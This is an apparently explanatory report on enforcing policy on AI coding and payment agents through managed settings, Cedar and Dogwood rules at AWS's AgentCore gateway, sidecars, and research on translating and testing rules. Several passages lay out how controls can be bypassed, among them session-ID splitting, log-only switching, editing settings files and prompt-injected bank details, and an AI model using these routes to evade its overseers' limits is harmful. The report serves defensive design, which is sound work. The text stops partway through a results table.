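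Coding agents often run on developers' own computers, where they can read files and run commands without passing through a central gateway, so firms need a way to set limits on each machine. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, administrators can deploy managed settings, which take priority over a developer's own settings and those of a project (Anthropic, *Deploy managed settings*). Anthropic's example stops Claude Code from reading files that commonly hold passwords and turns off a mode that lets developers bypass permission checks.

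Any level of settings can contain permission rules, so giving managed settings priority doesn't by itself keep out a developer's own rules. To exclude them, an administrator has to turn on a separate lock that makes Claude Code use only the managed rules. For a few settings, Claude Code still applies a stricter value from the developer, so developers can tighten those limits but not loosen them. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a similar arrangement for CoCo, the data company's coding agent, whose settings file sits in a system directory that only someone with administrator rights can change.

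Managed settings for Claude Code are weaker than a control on a server the developer can't reach. A developer with administrator rights on the machine can edit the settings file, although device-management software can restore it on a schedule. The settings also don't apply to other tools that call the same model. Firms can instead have Claude Code download its settings from Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer the firm doesn't manage, a user can bypass the downloaded settings even without administrator rights.

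Administrators can also cancel one another's limits. By default, Claude Code takes most settings from the highest-ranked managed source it finds and ignores the rest. If the security office installs a strict file on every machine and an IT manager later sets one unrelated preference in the web console, most of the limits in the file stop applying because the console ranks higher. Claude Code gives no warning, though its status command names the source it used. In newer versions, the command also lists the skipped sources, and an administrator can choose to merge the sources instead.

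Errors in these settings often remove limits, whereas a wrong identifier in Bedrock stops everything. If a managed file isn't valid JSON, the text format it uses, Claude Code ignores the whole file and carries on with any other settings it finds, so a misplaced comma could remove every limit in the file. Anthropic treats some individual settings more strictly. For example, if the whole list of approved tool servers is invalid, Claude Code treats it as empty and allows no tool servers. But an invalid minimum-version requirement has no effect, because Anthropic didn't want an administrator's mistake to stop developers from starting the program.

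### Rules in a repository

Firms can also keep rules in a repository, as they do with software, which records each version and who changed it. AWS recommends this for the rules in its agent gateway. If the invoice agent's builders want a limit of 20,000 euros, they propose a new version of the rule. Reviewers can compare the old and new text, and if the firm has made security review mandatory, the repository blocks the change until someone from the security office approves it. An automated process then loads the approved version into the policy engine, so builders can write the exact rule they want but can't put it into effect themselves.

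Builders could defeat this arrangement by turning off mandatory review, if they administered the repository, or by editing the automated process to load a different file. An administrator with direct access to the policy engine might change a live rule and leave the repository out of date. AWS lets administrators switch a single rule from enforced to log-only without changing its name, identifier or text, so reviewers who compare only the text would miss the change. The bank should also store each rule's enforcement mode in the repository, and allow only the automated process to change the live engine.

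A repository cannot enforce rules by itself, so firms combine it with a gateway or managed settings. *Claude Code*, a personal set-up guide, keeps the managed settings file in a repository but installs a separate copy that only the computer's administrator can edit. If the system directory were linked to the repository instead, any program running under the developer's account, including Claude Code itself, could rewrite the policy.

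### Who checks the security office

Central rules give a few administrators power over every builder's agents. In Claude Code's web console, only people with an Owner role can edit managed settings. But a single Owner can save a change, and users receive it when they next start the program or at its hourly check. The editor warns of some errors but still lets the Owner save.

AWS's sample administrator role lets one person both write a rule and attach it. Whoever writes the rule also needs permission to call the gateway, because AWS checks each new rule against the gateway's list of actions. If the gateway accepts calls from AWS accounts, the same person might be able to raise the payment limit and then make the payment.

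A firm can reduce this risk by requiring two people for each change. A repository can enforce the requirement if nobody has direct access to the live rules. Where a console lets one person save a change immediately, the firm has to rely on staff to follow a procedure, then compare the audit log with the approved changes. Anthropic's audit log identifies the account that made each change and refers to the old and new values. The comparison can reveal an unauthorised change, but only after it has taken effect.

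Two-person approval can delay the response to an attack. The bank could let one person tighten a rule in an emergency but always require two people to loosen one. It should limit how many agents an emergency change can affect, since a mistake in a stricter rule can stop legitimate work across the firm.

Two reviewers can overlook the same mistake, so the bank should also introduce rules in stages. If it wants to require that every payment settle an approved bill, it can first run that rule in log-only mode while the existing limits remain in force. The policy engine then counts the payments whose outcome the new rule would have changed. If there are forty in a week, staff can check whether the payments were improper or the purchasing system had recorded genuine approvals late.

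AWS treats a sustained count of zero as evidence that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But a two-week trial in spring wouldn't show much about how the rule affects payments the bank makes only at the end of the year. The new rule also can't stop a subscription renewal during the trial, because the bank isn't enforcing it yet. Once the results look sound, the bank can enforce the rule on one department's gateway before extending it to others.

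Internal audit, the third line, should check whether this division of powers works in practice. Auditors need to be able to read the rules, approvals and logs without depending on the security office for access. They can compare the live rules with the approved versions and trace a sample of changes to the two people responsible. They must also check each rule's enforcement mode, because AWS can list a rule with the status "ACTIVE" when its mode is "LOG_ONLY", which means it blocks nothing.

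Auditors can also test the controls directly, using a builder's account in a test environment. They can try to switch the gateway to log-only mode, attach a different policy engine, create a new gateway, and call the payment system without going through any gateway. If any of these attempts succeeds, builders can bypass the payment limit even though they can't edit it.

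## Turning written policy into rules a machine can check

Suppose the bank's payments policy includes the sentence "the agent may pay approved suppliers up to 10,000 euros but may not enter contracts." A clerk could follow this and ask a manager about doubtful cases, but a policy engine can only compare values, such as an amount with a limit or a name with a list. Someone therefore has to turn each phrase into a comparison, which also means deciding points that the policy left open.

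### The facts behind one sentence

An access rule usually has four parts: the principal (the account making the request), the action, the resource (the thing the action affects), and any conditions. The bank's sentence divides up as follows.

| Part | Wording in the policy | What the engine compares | Where the fact comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | "the agent" | The invoice agent's account | Identity token |
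| Action | "may pay" | The name of the payment tool | Tool call |
| Resource | "approved suppliers" | The supplier and its approval status | Tool call for the supplier, purchasing system for the status |
| Condition | "up to 10,000 euros" | Amount and currency | Tool call |
| Condition | "may not enter contracts" | Whether the payment settles an approved bill | Purchasing system |

The language model writes the tool call, so a fact that appears only there may be wrong because of model error or prompt injection. In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a retailer's agent gets the customer's status from the identity token, which the model can't alter, and the order quantity from the tool call. The bank's engine can safely check an amount from the tool call if the payment system then pays exactly that amount. The supplier's approval status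 and the approved bill have to come from the purchasing system, so the gateway looks them up there and adds them to the request.

The ban on contracts needs the most interpretation, because nothing in a payment request shows whether it creates a contract. Requiring an approved bill stops the subscription renewal, but it only approximates the policy. It would block a deposit the bank already owes if nobody had entered a bill for it. It would also let the agent extend a contract for another year by paying an approved bill. The policy's owners have to decide whether they can accept both errors.

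### The rules in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules. AWS developed it and gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in late 2025, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). The bank could write its sentence as one permit rule and one forbid rule:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"payInvoice",
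  resource is Supplier
)
when {
  resource.approved &&
  context.currency == "EUR" &&
  context.amountInCents <= 1000000
};

forbid (
  principal == Agent::"invoice-agent",
  action == Action::"payInvoice",
  resource is Supplier
)
unless {
  context has settlesApprovedBill &&
  context.settlesApprovedBill
};
```

The round brackets hold the principal, action and resource. "Context" is the other information that comes with the request, and "&&" means "and". The permit rule matches a payment in euros of up to 1,000,000 cents (10,000 euros) to an approved supplier. The forbid rule matches every payment by the agent unless the purchasing system has confirmed that the payment settles an approved bill.

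The limit in a rule and the amount in the tool call must use the same unit. If the payment tool gave amounts in euros and the gateway passed them on unchanged, the same permit rule would allow payments of up to a million euros. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* makes the same point about the refund limit in a bank's written policy.

The forbid rule must also handle a missing fact. If a rule uses information missing from the request, Cedar skips the rule and reports the error alongside its decision. Skipping a permit rule is safe because it can only lead to a refusal, but skipping a forbid rule removes a prohibition. If the purchasing system were down, the renewal could go through. The words "context has settlesApprovedBill" prevent this by first checking that the fact is there. If it isn't, the "unless" exception fails and the forbid rule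 applies.

Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, and denies every other request. The order of the rules makes no difference. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar's decision program behaves this way.

Here is how the two rules apply to three requests. The purchasing system has an approved bill for each of the first two requests but not for the third, the renewal.

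| Request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 euros to an approved supplier | Matches | Does not match | Allow |
| 12,000 euros to the same supplier | Does not match, because the amount is too high | Does not match | Deny |
| 900-euro subscription renewal from an approved supplier | Matches | Matches | Deny |

Cedar refuses the second and third requests for different reasons. No rule permits the 12,000-euro payment, so Cedar refuses it by default. A permit rule matches the renewal, but the forbid rule overrides it. According to Cedar's documentation, the engine returns the rules that determined each decision. It would return the forbid rule for the renewal and an empty list for the 12,000-euro payment. Security staff reading the log can therefore tell whether the bank prohibited a payment or simply never permitted it.

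The bank would have got the same three answers with the approved-bill condition in the permit rule, but only a forbid rule still holds if someone later adds a broader permission. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends forbid rules for restrictions that nobody should override. The 10,000-euro limit appears only in the permit rule, so the bank also needs a third rule that forbids any payment above 1,000,000 cents.

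Many firms already use Open Policy Agent, another open-source policy engine, whose language, Rego, can express more than Cedar. For example, AWS says its own languages can't express a ban on wire transfers at weekends and on US bank holidays, whereas Rego has a function for the day of the week and can look up a date in a list of holidays. But Rego has no built-in permit and forbid rules, so policy writers have to write the default refusal themselves and decide what happens when one rule allows a request and another denies it. Cedar leaves out loops and other features that make programs hard to analyse, so a tool can check a set of Cedar rules against every possible request.

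### What analysis can prove

Cedar Analysis, an open-source tool from AWS, does this kind of checking by translating rules into mathematical formulas. A solver then searches for a request with a particular property, such as matching a given permit rule. If it proves that no such request exists, the rule never applies.

AWS gives three examples of mistakes in rules for the retailer's agent. One rule permits refunds only to customers whose status is both gold and platinum. No customer has two statuses, so the rule never applies; its author meant "or". Another permits a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, which covers every order. In the third example, one rule permits refunds of less than $100 to gold customers, but another forbids refunds of less than $500 to gold and platinum customers, so the first rule never takes effect. The tool also reports redundant rules.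 The bank's rules overlap on the subscription renewal, but that isn't a mistake, because the permit rule still lets the agent pay approved bills.

The tool can also compare two versions of a set of rules. In another AWS example, a rule permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule permits a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, even though the extra condition makes it look stricter. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive for discounts and equivalent for refunds. The bank could use this comparison when it reviews changes. If a builder describes a change to the payment rule as a tidy-up, the tool should report that the two versions are equivalent.

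When an administrator attaches rules to AWS's gateway, the service analyses the whole set and rejects the change if it finds an error. But an administrator can tell the service to ignore the findings, and AWS's sample command for creating a log-only rule does this. A bank that copied the command would add the rule even if the analysis found an error.

The analysis can pass a rule that doesn't match the written policy. If an engineer typed one zero too many and set the limit at 100,000 euros, the rule would still permit some payments, refuse others and conflict with no other rule. The analysis also assumes that the facts in a request are true, so it wouldn't detect a fraudster on the list of approved suppliers. It doesn't cover rules about earlier actions either. The next section discusses Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released for such rules. InfoQ reports that a set of rules that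 includes any of them can no longer go through the formal analysis.

### Translating policy with a language model

A firm with hundreds of pages of policy may not have enough staff who can write Cedar. Since March 2026, AWS has offered a service in which an administrator describes in English which tools an agent may use and under what conditions, and a language model drafts the Cedar rules. The service uses the tools' descriptions to generate a schema, which lists the valid tools and their inputs, and rejects any draft that refers to anything outside the schema. Cedar Analysis then checks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions. The model uses the errors to correct its draft.

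The wording has to be precise. AWS recommends replacing "when the amount is reasonable" with a figure and adding brackets to "A or B and C". It also recommends naming the user in each sentence, since "allow processing refunds under $500" doesn't specify who may process them.

A newer version of the service takes whole policy documents. It splits them into single rules and sets aside those it can't translate before the model drafts anything. AWS describes four kinds of rule that it sets aside:

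- Some rules aren't about a particular action, such as a duty to act in the customer's best financial interest.
- Some ask for a change to the data, such as removing a social security number from a note. A policy engine can refuse a request but can't edit it.
- Some need a feature that the language lacks, such as a calendar of bank holidays.
- Some need information from outside the agent's current session, such as a daily limit across all of a customer's sessions.

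A rule in this group may still be very important. The bank has to find another control for it or leave it to staff.

If the agent had access to a document-signing tool, the model could translate the bank's ban, "may not enter contracts", as a rule forbidding that tool. The rule would pass every check, but it wouldn't block the subscription renewal, which is a payment. AWS acknowledges that validation can't confirm that a rule matches what its author meant. Its service returns each rule next to the sentence it came from so that a person can compare them.

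AWS reports that its checks make the generated rules significantly more accurate but gives no figures. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives some for a related method. The system first builds a target that sets a floor (the requests the rules must allow) and a ceiling (the most they may allow) for each kind of request. A reviewer, either a person or another model, approves the target in small pieces, each linked to a sentence in the policy. A language model writes the rules only after this approval. The solver then checks the rules against the target and, if they fail, gives the model an example of a request that they wrongly allow or deny.

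Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 written requirements for which they had a correct set of rules. AutoCedar's rules allowed exactly the right requests in 178 cases, compared with 132 for the same model working alone. This suggests that a firm shouldn't enforce a model's first draft, but it doesn't measure AWS's service, because the model alone didn't have AWS's checks.

Of AutoCedar's 22 failures, three were runs that didn't finish. In the other 19, the rules passed every check but were still wrong, because the approved target was wrong. In 17 of these, the target required the rules to allow something they should have refused. At the bank, an error like that could allow a payment that nobody authorised. The results may overstate how well the method would work in practice. A language model wrote the requirements from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than most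 real policies, and the study didn't test how well people would review the targets.

Some of the most damaging errors come from the schema, before anyone writes a rule. In one of Vatsa and colleagues' examples, band members may download their band's album. If the schema records only that someone is a "band member", a member of any band can download it, and later checks won't catch the error. The bank could make the same mistake with "approved supplier", which might let a supplier approved by the catering department receive payments for IT equipment. In a test on hospital requirements, the model working alone decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly, largely because its schema was too general to make such distinctions.

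### Giving the policy to a judging model

Another approach leaves the policy in ordinary language and uses a separate model to judge whether each input or output complies. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) describes such a system, built at the data-storage company Pure Storage. A language model reads an application's design documents and code, picks out sentences that contain rules, and sorts them into permitted and forbidden inputs and outputs. Another model checks the sorting. The system adds examples from the documents and arranges the result as a "policy tree", which it turns into instructions for the judging model. Security engineers review these instructions before they take effect. The judging model then gives a verdict and a short reason, and the surrounding program allows the text, blocks it or raises an alert.

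Kholkar and Ahuja tried this on two of the company's applications, one for human resources and one for security operations. The first step performed poorly. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had drawn up for the human resources application and 19.4% of those for the security operations application. None of the other models found more than 18%. If the first step misses a rule and no reviewer notices, the judging model can't apply it.

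With the finished instructions, GPT-4o correctly judged between 68% and 73% of test inputs and outputs, depending on the application. Each application had only 100 inputs and 100 outputs. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first line of defence that passes ambiguous cases to people. But overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors let something harmful through. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. But a newer model would still read text that an attacker may have written, so prompt injection could affect the judge as well as the agent.

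A judging model could help the bank enforce its ban on contracts. It might detect from a supplier's letter that paying a bill would extend a subscription, even though the purchasing system shows the bill as approved. The bank could send such payments to a person and leave the Cedar rules in force for everything else. The model can't replace the 10,000-euro rule, which a policy engine applies without error.

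### Learning rules from past runs

Firms can also derive rules from what an agent normally does. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's runs during a trial period and uses them to set three kinds of limit. It refuses any sequence of tool uses that didn't occur in the trial. It groups similar tool inputs and works out a text pattern for each group, such as a particular folder and file type. It also sets ranges for measurements such as the time of day and the length of the model's output. In one example, an agent may read only text files, and only between 07:33 and 20:25.

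Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support agent. For each agent, they learned the rules from 60 ordinary runs, then tested them on 40 more ordinary runs and 10 with malicious or misleading input. The rules caught 18 of the 20 bad runs and wrongly rejected 8 of the 80 ordinary ones. Six more ordinary runs failed because the model invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools, and the rules flagged those errors too. With only 20 bad runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the system misses is wide, from about 1% to 32%. Some of the bad inputs were also easy to spot, such as an email address with no @ sign.

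The method needs enough clean examples. Patterns learned from 10 runs accepted almost any text, while patterns learned from 60 were much narrower. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing malicious happens during the trial, though staff can remove rare or odd inputs by hand. If the bank's invoice agent renewed a few subscriptions during its trial and nobody objected, the learned rules would allow renewals. They might also block a legitimate payment at 6 a.m. on the last day of the financial year because the agent had never run at that hour.

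Learned rules therefore describe what an agent usually does, and the bank still needs its written policy to define what the agent is allowed to do. Learned rules can help the security office notice behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule about. AgentGuardian also runs inside the agent's own code, where builders could remove it, so a bank that wanted the learned rules to be binding on builders would have to enforce them at the gateway.

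### Testing a rule before enforcing it

The bank should test its rules, however it produced them, on requests with known answers. The three payments above are a start. The security office could add payments of exactly 10,000 euros and of one cent more, a payment in dollars, and one for which the purchasing system returns no response. The finance department should write the expected answers from the policy without looking at the Cedar rules, since an engineer who misread the policy would probably make the same mistake in the tests.

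The bank can then replay past requests through the new rules. This tests the rules on cases nobody would have invented, but the bank needs to use the facts as they stood at the time. If it used today's list of suppliers, the rules would reject last year's payments to a supplier it has since dropped.

Replay results can be hard to interpret, as a hospital experiment shows. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate an 88-rule safety policy into Cedar. Earlier researchers had written the policy and turned 23 of its rules into controls by hand. Mondl, Maisel and Brock added rules from an existing set of hospital tools, then replayed recorded runs of agents that work with medical records. On ordinary tasks, the Cedar rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

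Mondl and colleagues present the high rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, but it could also mean that the rules would stop agents from doing their jobs. Two of the rules that fired most often require an agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before changing a record. A live agent might have responded to a refusal by asking for confirmation and then continuing, but a recorded run can't show whether it would. The rules can't block what an agent writes in a reply, because Cedar only checks tool calls. Mondl and colleagues, who work at the security company Sondera, report from their own field tests that developers turn protections off entirely when rules are too strict.

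Log-only mode avoids some of these problems because it tries rules on live payments, with current facts. But it can mislead when the bank tries several rules at once, because AWS evaluates each log-only rule with the rules already in force and ignores the other log-only rules. Suppose the bank tried its permit and forbid rules together on a gateway that didn't yet allow any payments. The log would show that the permit rule would let the subscription renewal through, and that the forbid rule would change nothing, since the gateway already refuses every payment. Each result would be accurate for that rule alone, but if both rules were in force, the forbid rule would block the renewal. The bank would learn more by running the whole policy engine in log-only mode in a test environment, which would evaluate the two rules together.

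AWS also warns that it may not finish evaluating the log-only rules for every request, and it publishes a separate count of these incomplete evaluations. The bank should check that count before treating a week without recorded changes as a good result.

The bank should repeat its tests when builders change the payment tool, even if the rules haven't changed. If an update switched the tool's amounts from cents to euros, the Cedar text would stay the same and Cedar Analysis would report no difference. A test that sends a payment of 10,001 euros through the real tool would reveal the problem, because the gateway would allow the payment.

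## Checking each tool call before it runs

Once the bank has tested its payment rules, a program has to apply them to every tool call before the payment system acts. AWS's AgentCore gateway, for example, does this with a policy engine. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the engine enforces the rules the same way regardless of how the developers wrote the agent.

### One request at the gateway

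To pay the 4,200-euro bill, the invoice agent's harness sends the gateway a message that names the payment tool and gives its inputs, such as the supplier, the account number and the amount. The message also includes an access token, as in a sample request from AWS, and can include a session ID that groups related requests.

The gateway verifies the token. The bank can also have it run an interceptor, the bank's own small program that inspects each request. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, tested an interceptor that checked which tools each group of users could call. When the interceptor refused a call, the gateway returned an error without contacting the tool. The bank could use an interceptor for a rule that Cedar can't express, such as a ban on payments at weekends. Builders must not be able to edit the interceptor, since it can block a payment just as a Cedar rule can.

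The gateway then arranges the request into the four parts that Cedar compares. The token supplies the principal, the tool's name supplies the action, and the tool's inputs become part of the context. In AWS's examples, the resource is the gateway. The bank's draft rules treat the supplier as the resource, so the bank would have to rewrite them for AgentCore and refer to the supplier as an input.

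If the engine allows the payment, the gateway calls the payment system and passes the result back to the harness. If the engine denies it, the payment system never receives the request. Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* reproduces a refusal message, "Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement", with a short note that no rule determined the decision. The agent sees this message and note when the engine refuses a call by default.

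This message doesn't explain what would have made the payment acceptable. A fuller message would help a properly working agent fetch the approved bill or pass the case to a person. But it would also help an agent following a fraudster's hidden instructions, which could split a large payment into smaller ones if the message gave the 10,000-euro limit. The bank could return a general instruction, such as "refer this payment to the accounts department", and keep the threshold in the log.

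When an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current rules would always block, as AWS explains. If the rules never let the invoice agent sign documents, the signing tool won't appear in its prompt. The gateway still has to check each call, because a model can request a tool that isn't on its list.

The gateway also denies calls when it can't get a decision from the engine. It needs permission to request decisions, to list the tools a caller may use and to read the engine's settings. AWS warns that without these permissions the gateway denies every tool call, even those a rule permits. Classmethod's engineer at first mistook such a fault for an ordinary refusal, although the error message was different. At the bank, a fault like this would stop every agent behind the gateway, but no payment would go through unchecked.

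AWS's monitoring service logs each decision. Since June 2026, the gateway has also been able to run content filters on the inputs and outputs of tool calls, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A rule can use a filter's score.

### Answers other than allow and deny

AgentCore's engine can only allow or deny a request. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose an engine that can also attach conditions. It takes a request with the same four parts as Cedar's and returns two things:

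Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, Π is the set of policies, d is the decision and Γ is a set of obligations. An obligation is another action that must happen, such as getting a person's approval, notifying someone or writing an audit record. For the subscription renewal, the engine could require approval from a manager authorised to sign contracts. Raghav and colleagues work at SuperAgentX, a supplier of agent software. Their paper describes a design, so it doesn't show that obligations work better in practice.

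Tallam also considers a choice between allow and deny too limited for agents. The five-plane architecture adds six responses: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, or roll back an effect. Rolling back a payment would be difficult, since the bank may not be able to recover money that has reached another bank.

AgentCore can approximate the approval condition with a rule about earlier actions. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool has approved the same sale within the past hour. The bank could do the same for renewals. The agent's first attempt would fail. It would then request approval through the tool, and a second attempt would succeed once the manager had agreed. The bank would have to ensure that only a person could approve a renewal.

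This method can't enforce approval by two different people. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* explains that a rule can count approvals but can't check that they came from different callers. If the bank wants two managers to approve large contracts, the approval tool itself has to check that the approvals came from different people.

### Four places for the check

A firm can check a tool call inside the agent's code, in a separate program beside the agent, at a shared gateway, or at the system that carries out the action.

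| Place | Information available | How a call can escape the check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's code | User's request, plan, generated code and draft answer | Builders remove or disable the check |
| Program beside the agent (sidecar) | Outgoing requests and messages, with context from the agent | Someone runs an agent without a sidecar, or the agent supplies false context |
| Shared gateway | Caller's account, tool, inputs and, for some rules, earlier calls | The call takes another route to the tool |
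| Target system | Its own records and every request it receives | The agent achieves the same effect through another system |

IBM's CUGA, an open-source agent, has checks built into its code. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes five kinds. An Intent Guard compares the user's request with a list of forbidden purposes before the agent starts planning. A Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the prompt, and a Tool Guide adds advice to the descriptions of tools. Tool Approval looks for calls to sensitive tools in the code the agent has written and, if it finds one, waits for a person to approve it. An Output Formatter restructures the final answer.

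In IBM's demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in a customer database, and the Intent Guard blocks the request. In a hypothetical next step, an attacker rewords the request and gets past the guard, which can miss requests because it relies on keywords and similar wording. The agent writes code to delete a database, but Tool Approval detects the call and pauses execution. The Playbook and Tool Guide only give the model advice, so neither can stop an action.

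These checks use information that never reaches a gateway, such as the agent's plan. But builders could remove them, just as they could remove AgentGuardian's learned rules. Tool Approval also has a setting that approves calls automatically. CUGA's checks can help builders make an agent follow procedures, but the security office can't rely on them to limit what builders do.

In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose giving every agent a sidecar, a separate program that runs beside the agent and handles its traffic. A central control plane holds the firm's rules and sends them to the sidecars, which decide on individual requests. The bank could change its payment limit in one place, and every sidecar would apply the new limit. A sidecar can allow a request, remove sensitive parts of it, refuse it or ask a person. Fixed rules handle clear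 cases, while a separate engine judges cases that depend on the user's intent or how sensitive the data is.

Tran and colleagues borrow this design from computer networks, in particular from Ethane, a 2007 system in which a central controller set the rules and simple switches enforced them. The rules worked only if all traffic passed through an enforcement point. They argue that leaving such functions to the machines at either end of a network makes sense only when those machines can do the whole job, and an agent that an attacker can manipulate can't reliably stop its own leaks. This is their reply to the familiar objection that the network itself should stay simple.

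Sidecars could also check messages between agents, which may never pass through a tool gateway. A sidecar could compare the sender, the recipient, the task and the type of data before letting a message through. For example, it could let a patient's medical details go to a health application that needs them, but not to a restaurant-booking service.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the proposal. An attacker who controls the agent could feed false context to the engine that judges unclear cases. The sidecar checks what the agent sends but not what it receives, and it can't control what an outside service does with data. Fixed rules also work less well when agents create other agents as they run. The paper presents a design without measurements, so it doesn't show how well sidecars would catch bad requests or how much they would slow agents down.

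The target system often has the most reliable facts. The bank's payment system records what the bank has paid that day, including payments by staff and other agents, so it can cap the daily total however a request arrives. But it has no record of what the agent did elsewhere, such as reading a suspicious PDF a few minutes earlier. Tallam objects to having each system decide separately because each has only part of the context. Some older systems may not support new rules.

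The bank could enforce limits common to all its agents at the gateway, and limits on payment amounts and daily totals in the payment system. Developers could add checks inside their agents to catch mistakes early, but the central limits would not depend on those checks.

### Traffic outside the gateway

AgentCore's engine can block only the calls that reach its gateway, so the bank also has to close the agent's other routes to the payment system.

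An agent's written replies also bypass checks on tool calls. If a supplier asks the invoice agent what the bank pays a competitor, the agent could reveal the price in its answer without calling a tool. Removing its email tool would not help if the supplier was using a chat window. The bank would have to filter the replies or prevent the agent from accessing the competitor's prices.

### Permitted payments that add up

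Each of twelve 9,500-euro payments is under the 10,000-euro limit, but together they move 114,000 euros. Cedar would allow all twelve because it always returns the same decision for the same request, regardless of earlier requests. InfoQ notes that auditing and automated reasoning both depend on this property.

In August 2026 AWS added temporal policies, which are rules that take earlier actions into account. It announced them in *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. Administrators write these policies in Dogwood, which extends Cedar. The engine keeps a history for each session, a series of requests that share a session ID. It records a request event when it authorises a call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when a rule refuses the call or the tool fails.

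A Dogwood rule can require that a particular event happened within a set period, or that nothing has cancelled it since. It can also count events or add up amounts. For example, the bank could forbid any payment that would bring a session's 24-hour total above 50,000 euros. The first five payments of 9,500 euros would total 47,500 euros. The engine would refuse the sixth because it would bring the total to 57,000 euros.

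The engine includes the current request in the total, so the rule's author has to choose carefully between "greater than" and "greater than or equal to". In an AWS example, a rule refuses a transfer if the total is greater than or equal to 3,000. Two transfers of 1,000 go through, but the rule refuses the third because it would bring the total to exactly 3,000. If the bank wanted to allow a total of exactly 50,000 euros, its rule would have to use "greater than".

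The same feature could stop the fraudster who hides a new bank account number in a PDF bill. In another AWS example, an agent may transfer money only to an account returned by an earlier lookup in the same session. The bank could require the account number in each payment to match the one returned by its supplier register. The model might still copy the false number from the bill, but the engine would refuse the payment. This check would fail if the fraudster had persuaded someone to change the register.

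The bank could use a similar rule for the subscription renewal, permitting a payment only if the purchasing system had returned an approved bill for the same supplier and amount. It would also need a rule that lets the agent look up the bill. Otherwise the engine would refuse the lookup and record an error instead of a response, so the payment rule would never match.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a copy of an AWS post, describes an agent that approves and denies the same insurance claim within seconds. An insurer could prevent this with one rule that forbids denying a recently approved claim and another that forbids approving a recently denied one. Either rule alone would catch the conflict in only one order.

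Timing can weaken some of these rules. AWS shows how to make an approval valid for only one transfer. But the engine treats a transfer as complete only after it has recorded the response, so if the agent sent two payments at once, both might pass on one approval. The payment system should therefore also reject a second payment for the same bill.

A more serious weakness is that the gateway relies on the caller to supply the session ID, which for the invoice agent comes from code that its builders control. A new ID starts an empty history, so the agent could split its twelve payments into three sessions of five, five and two. No session would exceed 50,000 euros, but the full 114,000 euros would leave the bank.

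A builder could bypass the limit by accident, since they might reasonably start a new session for each bill, and then no session would contain more than one payment. AWS says its limit on the number of calls is "not a security control against a determined caller", and its limit on total amounts also applies only within a session. Even if the security office had full control over the rule's wording, the way builders used sessions could determine whether it worked. To make the limit binding, the bank could enforce the daily total in the payment system or assign session IDs with a program that builders can't change.

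When an administrator adds or updates a temporal policy, the history also resets, because AWS ends the engine's active sessions for these policies. The next request in an old session fails, and the agent has to start a new one. If the invoice agent had already paid 47,500 euros that day, its total would return to zero.

AWS lets a condition in these rules look back no more than 24 hours, so the bank can't use one to enforce a monthly budget. Each policy engine can have up to 25 temporal policies, each with up to three temporal operators. The gateway and all its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region. If the security office ran a central gateway in its own AWS account, these rules wouldn't control calls to tools in the accounts department's AWS account.

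The August release also added rate limits to the gateway. They apply to each user's login identity, so starting a new session doesn't reset them. They can cap the number of requests, the amount of text a model processes, or the time a connection stays open, over a window of one second or one minute. They could stop an agent from rapidly repeating a failed call. But they don't track payment amounts, and twelve payments spread over an hour would probably not trigger them.

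### Facts missing from the request

A tool call can also break a policy because of a fact that does not appear in the request or in the agent's earlier actions. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", and the agent shares all three. Only human resources staff and managers may read the sheet, which contains guidance on pay. The user is allowed to share files and no attacker is involved, but the agent still breaks the policy because nothing it has read shows that the sheet is restricted.

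Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, built PhantomPolicy, a test set of 120 cases. In 60 cases the obvious response breaks a policy, and in 60 similar cases it is safe. The cases cover eight kinds of violation, such as emailing someone whose contract has ended or sending a partner a summary that draws on an internal report. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each attempted every case, and people reviewed what the agent did in each of the 600 runs.

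The study compared four methods:

| Method | Information available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Business data without policy labels | Broke policy in 286 of 300 risky runs |
| Policy in the prompt | The same data and general policy rules | Broke policy in 122 of 300 risky runs |
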